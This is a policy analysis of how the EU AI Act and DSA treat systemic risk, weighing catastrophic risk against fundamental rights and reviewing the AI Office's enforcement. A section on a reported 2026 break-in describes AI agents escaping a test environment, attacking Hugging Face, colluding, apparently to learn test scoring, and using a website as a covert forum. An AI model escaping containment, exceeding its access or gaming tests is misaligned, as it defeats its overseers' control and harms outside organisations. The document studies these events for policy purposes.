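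Vergnolle also asks whether the EU needed a new ban or should have enforced its existing rules more vigorously. Better enforcement might have been enough for Grok on X, but it would have done little about apps that no large platform operates.

### A joint assessment of model and platform

Hacker and colleagues want closer coordination between the two laws. Karathanasis wants companies to combine their risk management and paperwork where possible and report the same information "once only". One way to do both would be a joint assessment, in which the model's developers and the platform's staff examine a danger together.

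In a hypothetical example, users make 500,000 requests a day for sexualised images of real people. The model refuses 98% of them, and each image it makes gets 300 views on the platform.

| Safeguards | Images made per day | Views per day |
|---|---|---|
| Current safeguards | 10,000 | 3 million |
| Model refuses 99.5% of requests | 2,500 | 750,000 |
| Platform cuts views to 75 per image | 10,000 | 750,000 |

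The model's developers might think a refusal rate of 98% is good until the platform's staff tell them how many requests there are. Of the last two measures, only better refusals reduce the number of images made, but the platform's staff might think the two are equally good because both reduce views by three-quarters. A joint assessment would show both facts to the people choosing the safeguards.

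It could also save work. Over two years, a company in this position might have to produce two DSA assessments, pay for two audits and, if it follows the Code of Practice, update its model report four times. Several of these documents could repeat the same tests. Karathanasis argues that vague terms in both laws make this worse because companies assess too much to be safe, and that the cost particularly discourages small businesses from innovating. That last point is weaker here because the overlap mainly affects companies that run very large platforms.

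The two assessments could share a section on how the model behaves inside the platform and cover their remaining risks separately. Merging them completely would be a mistake, because the DSA assessment covers a service and becomes public, while the model report covers a model wherever people use it and stays largely confidential. A platform that licenses its model from another company might also struggle to get the test results it needs.

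A shared section would also make omissions more serious. If X left Grok out of a joint assessment, the danger would not be examined under either law. Vergnolle wants the Commission to define which related systems a platform must include and to stop companies from leaving out integrated services. This rule would have to come before any "once only" system, because otherwise X could use that system to avoid assessing Grok at all.

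## What companies and the AI Office have done since August 2025

The AI Act's duties for model providers took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year, companies decided whether to sign the Code of Practice and how much to publish about their models' risks. The AI Office has since begun to use its powers, mainly on security and loss of control.

### Who signed the Code

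The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, had about 25 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. It therefore agreed to assess the four specified systemic risks, but must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

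Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the first list of signatories either.

Companies that don't sign the code of practice have the same legal duties as those that do. The Commission warns in its guidelines that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. But Meta, which did not sign, can still argue that some of the four risks specified in the code are not systemic.

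A signature doesn't prove much about a company's conduct. xAI had signed the safety chapter months before the scandal over Grok's sexualised images.

### What the published frameworks cover

Each signatory must have a safety framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. Several companies had one before the Code existed, and the chairs built on them. The table shows what four signatories assessed in 2025, based on Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September). Companies revise these documents, so the table doesn't describe what they assess now.

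| Company | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Any risk to fundamental rights among the main risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | In part, through advanced autonomy | No | No |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological under study | Yes | In part, through self-improvement and research on autonomy | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Under review, with no formal threshold | In part, through automated AI research | No | No |
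| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an exploratory approach | Yes | No |

Only Google's framework, the one published after the Code, covered all four specified risks. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a main risk in April 2025, three months before the Code required signatories to cover manipulation.

None of the four companies listed discrimination or harm to privacy as a main risk. OpenAI's framework covered "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A hiring model could treat a million people unfairly without coming near either figure.

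OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 reports on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, respectively, gave results on BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. But the companies treated bias as an ordinary quality of the model, separate from the risks that could stop a release. A poor score did not trigger safeguards fixed in advance, whereas evidence of a dangerous biological capability could.

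A company that wants to follow the Code can start from a template by the independent evaluator METR, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). As in the Code, the template's imaginary developer always selects the four specified risks, but selects a risk to fundamental rights only if it meets further conditions. The template lists bias among the tendencies to consider, but has no worked example of how to assess discrimination. For cyber offence, by contrast, it suggests a precise threshold, which a model reaches if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours.

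The August 2025 version went further than the Code in one respect, by having the developer explain in its public model cards why it had included or excluded each risk. Outsiders could then see that the developer had considered discrimination and read its reasons for excluding it. METR wrote the template for a developer concerned with catastrophic risk and does not present it as an ideal framework.

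The November version also draws on California's Senate Bill 53, which deals with catastrophic risk. A company that writes one framework for both laws has another reason to organise it around weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and to address harm to fundamental rights in other documents.

The public documents are only part of the record, because companies send their full model reports to the AI Office. If a public framework omits discrimination, we can infer only that the company did not present it as a main systemic risk. The company may still have considered it or tested for it, but applicants, researchers and employers can't check what it decided. Similarly, a framework that includes a risk, such as loss of control, doesn't show that the company tested for it well.

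### The AI Office's powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), order corrective measures or restrict a model (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101), as 高 explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

The definition of systemic risk affects how the Commission can use its enforcement powers. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. Suppose officials test a model and find that it ranks Roma applicants too low. Before they could use this power to demand a correction, they would need good grounds for thinking that the bias was a systemic risk, including that it was specific to high-impact capabilities. The link to capabilities would be easier to show for a model that had escaped its developer's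 control.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% figure is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

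The office has few people for this work. Days before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the responsible unit had 36 staff. By late September, the New York Times reported that the AI safety unit had about 40 and that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement, according to a summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The chairs had written the Code's safety chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, so a unit of 36 has roughly two to seven people for each. That may be enough to read a company's reports, but evaluating a frontier model could occupy a whole team for weeks. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030.

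To gather more information, the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These could help with both catastrophic risk and fundamental rights. An engineer can report in confidence that her employer has hidden a dangerous test result, and a recruitment company can complain if a model's provider withholds documentation the company needs to check for bias. The whistleblower tool also partly meets the request by the Code's chairs for a dedicated channel.

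### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described some of the Commission's questions to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but confirmed that some makers of the most advanced models had received requests. The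 Commission left out others because it had already held close discussions with them.

A separate set of questions on copyright went to more than 30 companies, including those that had not published the required summary of their training data. Companies must answer formal requests. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

Virkkunen's description doesn't mention discrimination or privacy. The questions are not public, and an answer about outside evaluation or monitoring could cover bias as well as cyberattacks. The Charter protects intellectual property, so copyright is also a fundamental right, but the copyright rules apply to every general-purpose model and don't concern systemic risk. As far as the public record shows, the office began with model security and outside checks. Rights groups had also asked for outside checks.

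The AI Office also works on other fundamental rights, mostly under different parts of the law. In November it was consulting on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment that some users of high-risk AI systems must carry out from December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the draft. The same month, the Act's advisory forum elected Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two co-chairs. She had co-written one of the sharpest criticisms of the Code's third draft, so the office now gets regular advice from a critic of its approach to rights.

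Because ChatGPT is designated as a search engine under the DSA, the Commission can also use that law to address its risks. Uuk summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, who regards the DSA as the main law for ChatGPT's risks to rights, elections and minors, and the AI Act as necessary for how the model is built and trained. She wants the teams enforcing the two laws to develop a shared risk matrix. This division between the laws makes sense for ChatGPT, but it would not help with a model that companies use only inside their own hiring software.

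### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent investigation published by METR in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

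The number of agents matters for the legal category. Hacker and colleagues had criticised the AI Act for overlooking dangers that arise when many agents interact, and in this case the agents' interaction was part of the danger.

Brando Benifei reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a corporate blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office, but Benifei's complaint could still be fair if that report came after the blog post or if the office didn't tell Parliament about it.

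Two other incidents did not lead to formal reports. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. In the other incident, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. The AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Office had received no official report.

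Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. The pattern suggests that OpenAI interprets the duty narrowly. In early September, before the RubyGems case became public, the Commission warned developers to take incident reporting seriously.

Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act's definition of a serious incident supports this worry, because it lists particular harms and doesn't mention loss of control. An agent's escape could be a warning of something much worse, but the developer may not have to report it under the Act if the agent copied no personal data and did no lasting damage.

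If the agent instead copied 50,000 people's private messages, that would probably breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, so the company would have to report it. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to rights more firmly than loss of control, the reverse of the Code's list of mandatory risks. The Code partly fills this gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches, but only for companies that have signed it.

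### Whether the AI Act covers the break-in

Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported that senior Commission officials responded to the incidents on 31 July by saying developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. Formal questions about the incidents followed in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reported that the AI Office had found OpenAI and Anthropic's voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

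Uuk reports that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The question about effects in the EU matters because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the Union market. The table shows how each side might argue about this condition and the others.

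| Condition | Argument that the break-in meets it | Argument that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The agents did something that no person had directed them to do | OpenAI may have been able to shut them down throughout |
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Weaker models would be much less able to escape and attack another company | Weaker models also disobey instructions |
| Significant impact on the Union market | Many European developers rely on Hugging Face | The intrusion itself may have harmed few companies in the EU |
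| Can spread across the value chain | Companies build products on models that Hugging Face hosts | The harm did not pass through products built on OpenAI's models |

OpenAI's best arguments are in the last two rows. But the Commission wouldn't have to prove that this break-in was a systemic event. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks, and a limited incident can be evidence that a company misjudged a larger risk. If 700 agents can attack a company whose systems they were never meant to reach, a provider should at least ask what they could do to a hospital or a bank.

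The more difficult objection is that the incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers contest the Act's reach, and Article 2(8) excludes testing and development before a model is on the market. A company could therefore argue that the Act does not cover what a model does in the laboratory, even if the model gets out.

The answer may depend on which model was involved. Stan reported in July that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, was one of two that broke out. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exclusion for testing before release would be a weak defence for it. An unreleased model is a harder case, because the Commission would have to rely on its own broad reading of Article 55.

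People familiar with the matter suggested to Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, a narrower theory summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The alleged breach would then be the company's failure to foresee and prevent the escape, rather than the escape itself. This fits the wording of Article 55 well, but the exclusion remains a problem because a company can only breach a duty that already applies to it.

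### From questions to formal investigations

Members of the European Parliament from different political groups have pressed the Commission to do more. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative and ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such rapid change. Other members have proposed new rules on liability for harm caused by AI.

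In November two MEPs, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, signed an open letter to EU leaders with The Future Society, Pour Demain, the French group CeSIA and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories described the summer's events as loss-of-control incidents and called for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, including model evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

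That last demand would help people concerned about fundamental rights as well as those concerned about catastrophic risk. An office able to verify a company's cyber-offence results would have much of the staff and access needed to verify a claim that a model treats job applicants equally. The letter, as Uuk summarises it, concentrates on cyberattacks and loss of control. The Future Society and Pour Demain had also signed the March 2025 joint letter asking for fundamental rights to be put on the mandatory list.

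On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its requests. If the investigations go ahead, the Commission will have to take a position on how far the Act applies inside a developer's laboratory, and a company that disagrees can ask the EU courts to decide.

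## Arguments for and against one category for both concerns

A single legal category would bridge the two concerns if it did three things:

- gave both of them legal standing, so that companies and regulators had to deal with each
- led to safeguards that reduce both kinds of risk
- kept either concern from taking the staff, money and attention that the other needs

A law could easily do one of these and fail at the others. For example, it might name both discrimination and loss of control, but companies might test for only one.

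### Legal standing for both concerns

Catastrophic risk does not clearly fall under any area of EU law, which leaves national security mainly to the member states. Because the AI Act defines systemic risk partly through fundamental rights, people who fear a pandemic or a model escaping human control can draw on established rights law. The Charter protects the right to life, so preventing mass death also protects rights.

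The AI Act could have covered catastrophic risk without putting fundamental rights in the same category. The Spanish presidency's draft of 28 November 2023 defined systemic risk without mentioning them, and the words "public health" and "public security" in the final definition cover most catastrophes. California's Senate Bill 53 deals with catastrophic risk alone. The benefit of a shared category was probably more political than legal. Groups with different concerns supported binding rules on models in 2023, and in March 2025 rights groups and AI safety groups signed the same letter about the Code of Practice.

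Rights groups gained more from the law itself. Most rules on discrimination apply to the employer or bank that uses an AI system, or to the company that sells it, but Article 55 applies to the company that trained the model, which is often the only one able to retrain it. This protection is weak in practice because the Code lets a provider drop discrimination from its list of risks. Still, rights groups can urge the AI Office to question that decision, which would be much harder if the Act gave model developers no duties on rights.

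Some researchers have also grouped the two concerns together. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 documents selected from 1,781 and identified 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. Their list includes loss of control alongside discrimination and fundamental rights, as well as environmental damage, concentrated power and harm to animals. By a rough comparison, eight of the 13 categories have no close counterpart among the four risks that the Code always requires signatories to assess.

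The taxonomy is weak evidence that these risks belong together. The researchers adopted the AI Act's definition and took some of their search terms from its examples, so they were likely to find a category about as wide as the Act's. They recorded what academics up to 2024 had described as large-scale risks, without judging whether they were plausible.

### Whether the same safeguards work for both

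An outside evaluator with access to a model can test both whether it explains how to grow a dangerous virus and whether it ranks women's CVs too low. If most safeguards worked like this, people concerned about catastrophic risk and people concerned about fundamental rights would have good reason to support the same rules. An expert survey from August 2024, almost a year before the final Code, gives some idea of how much the safeguards for the two concerns overlap.

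*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts, out of 303 invited, on 27 measures. The measures came from the literature and were chosen after 15 people at a California conference had rated a longer list. The experts' fields were AI safety (29), discrimination and bias (14), democratic processes (13), CBRN (12) and critical infrastructure (8). They rated how well each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN and other serious risks to public health, and harmful bias. The researchers asked them to assume that the law required the measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised it.

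The table shows the eight measures the researchers recommended. The percentages show how many experts agreed that a measure would work, for the kind of risk with the least agreement and the kind with the most.

| Measure | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% | 75% | 9 |
| Risk assessment before release | 70% | 86% | 16 |
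| Outside review of how a company tests its models | 63% | 83% | 20 |
| Risk committees, internal auditors and similar bodies | 59% | 79% | 20 |
| Reports of incidents and security threats | 70% | 91% | 21 |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62% | 87% | 25 |
| Red lines set by a third party | 51% | 78% | 27 |
| Filters on what goes into and comes out of a model | 51% | 84% | 33 |

A majority thought that each of the eight measures would work for all four kinds of risk. Agreement varied least across the risks for whistleblower protection, which can expose almost any danger a company is hiding. It varied most for filters, probably because they need something recognisable to search for, such as the genome of a virus, and an unfair CV score looks like any other number.

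The experts' comments also suggest that the two concerns share ways of supervising companies more than ways of changing models. Several experts thought that assessments before release would work better for CBRN and infrastructure risks, which are more concrete, than for harm to democracy. Safety drills seemed useful for emergencies but not for a bias that develops slowly. Some experts thought developers might be able to remove a model's knowledge of pathogens, but many doubted that they could remove prejudice in the same way. Access for outside researchers seemed particularly helpful with bias, because minority groups could test models without paying large sums.

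Uuk and colleagues did not ask about loss of control, so their survey cannot show that any measure reduces both that risk and discrimination. Twice as many AI safety experts as discrimination experts took part, only 8% of respondents worked in industry, and another 29 people started the survey but did not finish it. The experts gave opinions about the measures, not evidence that the measures had worked, and they had in mind 2024 models such as GPT-4o.

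The assumption that companies and regulators would carry out the measures well now looks optimistic. Incident reporting had the highest agreement of any measure, and Article 55 requires it, yet the AI Office received no official report about the activity of OpenAI's agents on RubyGems. Outside evaluation has to cover discrimination only if the provider has kept it on its list of risks, so the unequal legal standing of the two concerns can prevent them from sharing a safeguard that would suit both.

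### Gradual harm that ends in catastrophe

Some harms that concern rights groups might also contribute to a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In the "decisive" case, a very powerful AI causes a sudden disaster. In the "accumulative" case, smaller harms weaken institutions, markets and trust over years, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse.

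In Kasirzadeh's account, manipulation, disinformation, surveillance, discrimination and insecure systems could use up a society's ability to cope, and each could make the others worse. A bank can fail in the same way. With €50 million in capital, it can survive a loss of €10 million. If it first loses €9 million a year for five years, it has only €5 million left, and the same €10 million loss makes it insolvent, even though the earlier losses are most of the cause.

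Kasirzadeh argues that this view can reconcile people who seem to disagree about AI risk. Someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe would have a reason to reduce discrimination and disinformation now. The view also fits Recital 110's idea of a chain reaction better than most of the recital's other examples do.

The theory is hard to apply, however. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, and no accepted theory of social systems could supply them. Societies also repair themselves in ways the bank in the example does not, by passing laws, replacing governments and rebuilding trust, so harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than the repairs. Because each company assesses its own models, no company would see the total harm.

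Even if the theory is correct, many people who care about rights would also object to its reasoning, which treats discrimination as important because it might contribute to a collapse. Bias against a minority of 20,000 people would probably never threaten a whole society, but it would still wrong each of them. An engineered pandemic could also kill millions without years of social decline beforehand, so providers would still have to test separately for sudden dangers.

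### Political choices made by companies

Griffin criticised the DSA for leaving political choices to companies. Palumbo (2025), in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, turns a similar concern into a constitutional argument about both laws. The Court of Justice has held that some choices belong to the EU's legislature (Parliament and the Council), which cannot delegate them to companies, agencies or the Commission. These include how to balance competing interests in a controversial matter, and when to allow serious interference with fundamental rights. For example, lawmakers must set coastguards' powers to detain people they intercept at sea.

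The DSA and the AI Act leave companies and the Commission to decide what counts as harm to civic discourse, public security or society as a whole. They may also have to decide when to limit someone's rights in order to prevent that harm. For instance, a platform might make lawful but misleading posts less visible before an election because it considers them a systemic risk. Palumbo thinks this may give political discretion to bodies that should not have it. Without objective criteria, arbitrary decisions also become more likely.

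Parliament and the Council chose these duties, and none of the judgments Palumbo relies on concerned a company's duty to assess risks. The court might distinguish between a coastguard's power to detain people and a platform's power over its own recommendations. Palumbo also mentions a narrower reading of the DSA, under which the Commission cannot require new restrictions on particular kinds of lawful content. The EU courts have not yet decided whether this reading is correct.

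The argument applies more strongly to some risks than to others. Palumbo points out that courts, lawmakers and scholars have defined fundamental rights in detail, unlike civic discourse. Companies therefore have far more guidance for assessing discrimination, including decades of judgments, than for assessing damage to public debate. By this standard, discrimination is one of the more suitable risks for companies to assess, yet the Code lets them drop it.

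Even with separate categories, someone would have to decide how small a chance of mass death is acceptable. With a shared category, someone must also make the political choice of how to divide effort between catastrophic risk and fundamental rights. A provider with €10 million for testing might spend €9 million on tests for weapons risks and loss of control and €1 million on tests for bias, without any elected body having approved the split.

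### A category that preserves uncertainty

Carey argues that the AI Act builds uncertainty about advanced AI into the law instead of resolving it. Lawmakers did not know which dangers would matter, so they adopted a term whose meaning others would have to settle later. Any law on a new technology faces a version of this problem. Vague rules can adapt as the technology changes, but they leave companies unsure what the law requires, and rules detailed enough to tell them soon go out of date.

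The flexibility has had some value. In 2023, few people would have thought to write a rule about agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, but in 2026 the Commission could question OpenAI without waiting for a new law. The disadvantage is that OpenAI can dispute whether the Act applies.

Carey also expects developers to concentrate on risks they can measure and model technically. His example is the third draft of the Code, which moved fundamental rights to the secondary list. Measurability explains only part of that change. Developers already have numerical tests for bias, such as BBQ, while loss of control stayed on the main list although it is at least as hard to measure. The chairs' interpretation of "specific to" explains the difference better. Carey's explanation may fit elections more closely, because there is no agreed measure of damage to public debate.

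A more practical criticism is that the category applies to models, while most people use finished products. Suppose a company builds a companion app on a model with systemic risk, and five million people confide in it. Unless the app is one of the Act's high-risk uses, the Act may require little of its maker beyond meeting the transparency rules. Carey calls this a regulatory "blind spot". This gap probably matters more for rights than for loss of control, because the harm from bias or manipulation depends heavily on how a product uses the model, whereas a model could escape before anyone has built a product on it. But as Carey acknowledges, giving similar duties to everyone who builds on these models could overwhelm smaller companies.

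### Competition for attention

Many critics fear that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one version of this worry, in which talk of extinction creates hype and attracts investment, which then distracts from present harm. The paper suggests that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and questions whether more investment would necessarily distract anyone. But it accepts that technology executives could create a distraction by opposing regulation while promoting self-regulation.

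Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

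The items about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the items rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment did not find this drop. Its participants also considered AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

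The experiments are good evidence against a simple form of the worry, but reading a few headlines is very different from years of public debate. People can also worry about two things at once, but an official who spends the week on a cyberattack has no time that week for biased hiring. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether existential risk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

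The EU record so far, from the Code's mandatory list to the AI Office's first questions, is consistent with that argument, but it does not show that catastrophic risk displaced fundamental rights. The break-in at Hugging Face gave the office an urgent reason to start with security. Without the AI Act's upper tier, the office might have had even less power to question model developers about bias.

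Adding risks to the mandatory list can also leave less time to test for each one. A provider with 260 days of expert testing time could spend 65 days on each of the Code's four risks, but only 20 on each of the 13 categories in the taxonomy. People worried about catastrophe therefore have some reason to want a short list, even if they consider discrimination a serious harm.

### Alternative designs

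Lawmakers could create two categories instead of one. The first would cover catastrophic risk from the most capable models, much as California's law does. The second would cover large-scale harm to rights from any model, advanced or not, so nobody would need to show that discrimination was specific to high-impact capabilities. Each category could have its own tests, limits and staff.

If the two concerns had separate categories, some dangers would be hard to classify, such as mass manipulation or a small group using AI to seize power. Lawmakers could also delay one set of rules without the other, as they did when the Digital Omnibus postponed only the duties for high-risk uses.

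Lawmakers could also keep one broad concept, defined by the harm alone, as Hacker and colleagues propose, but set separate thresholds for the duties. The threshold could be based on capabilities for duties concerning weapons and loss of control, and on the number of users for duties concerning discrimination.

The table applies these designs to two invented models. The first is an advanced model that has 200 customers and could help someone make a biological weapon. The second is an older, biased model with 50 million users.

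| Design | Advanced model with 200 customers | Older model with 50 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI Act | Provider must assess the risk of weapons | Provider may have nothing to assess, even if the Commission designates the model |
| Two categories | Duties on catastrophic risk | Duties on rights |
| One concept with two thresholds | Duties on catastrophic risk | Duties on rights |

The last two designs give the same results here but would work differently in practice. Two categories would make it easier to reserve money and staff for each concern. One concept would let a company assess mass manipulation once, without first deciding which category it belonged to. But the Commission would have to keep two thresholds up to date, and the debate over the existing threshold suggests this would be difficult.

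Specific bans, like the one on nudification systems, are the most direct answer to Palumbo's objection, because elected politicians decide what to ban. Such bans would be less useful against new kinds of catastrophic risk, which lawmakers cannot yet describe.

A smaller change would be to revise the Code to require signatories always to assess large-scale discrimination, as they do loss of control, while letting them use criteria other than capability tiers. This would not require amending the AI Act, but it would not bind companies that refuse to sign, and providers could object that the Code went beyond what the law requires.
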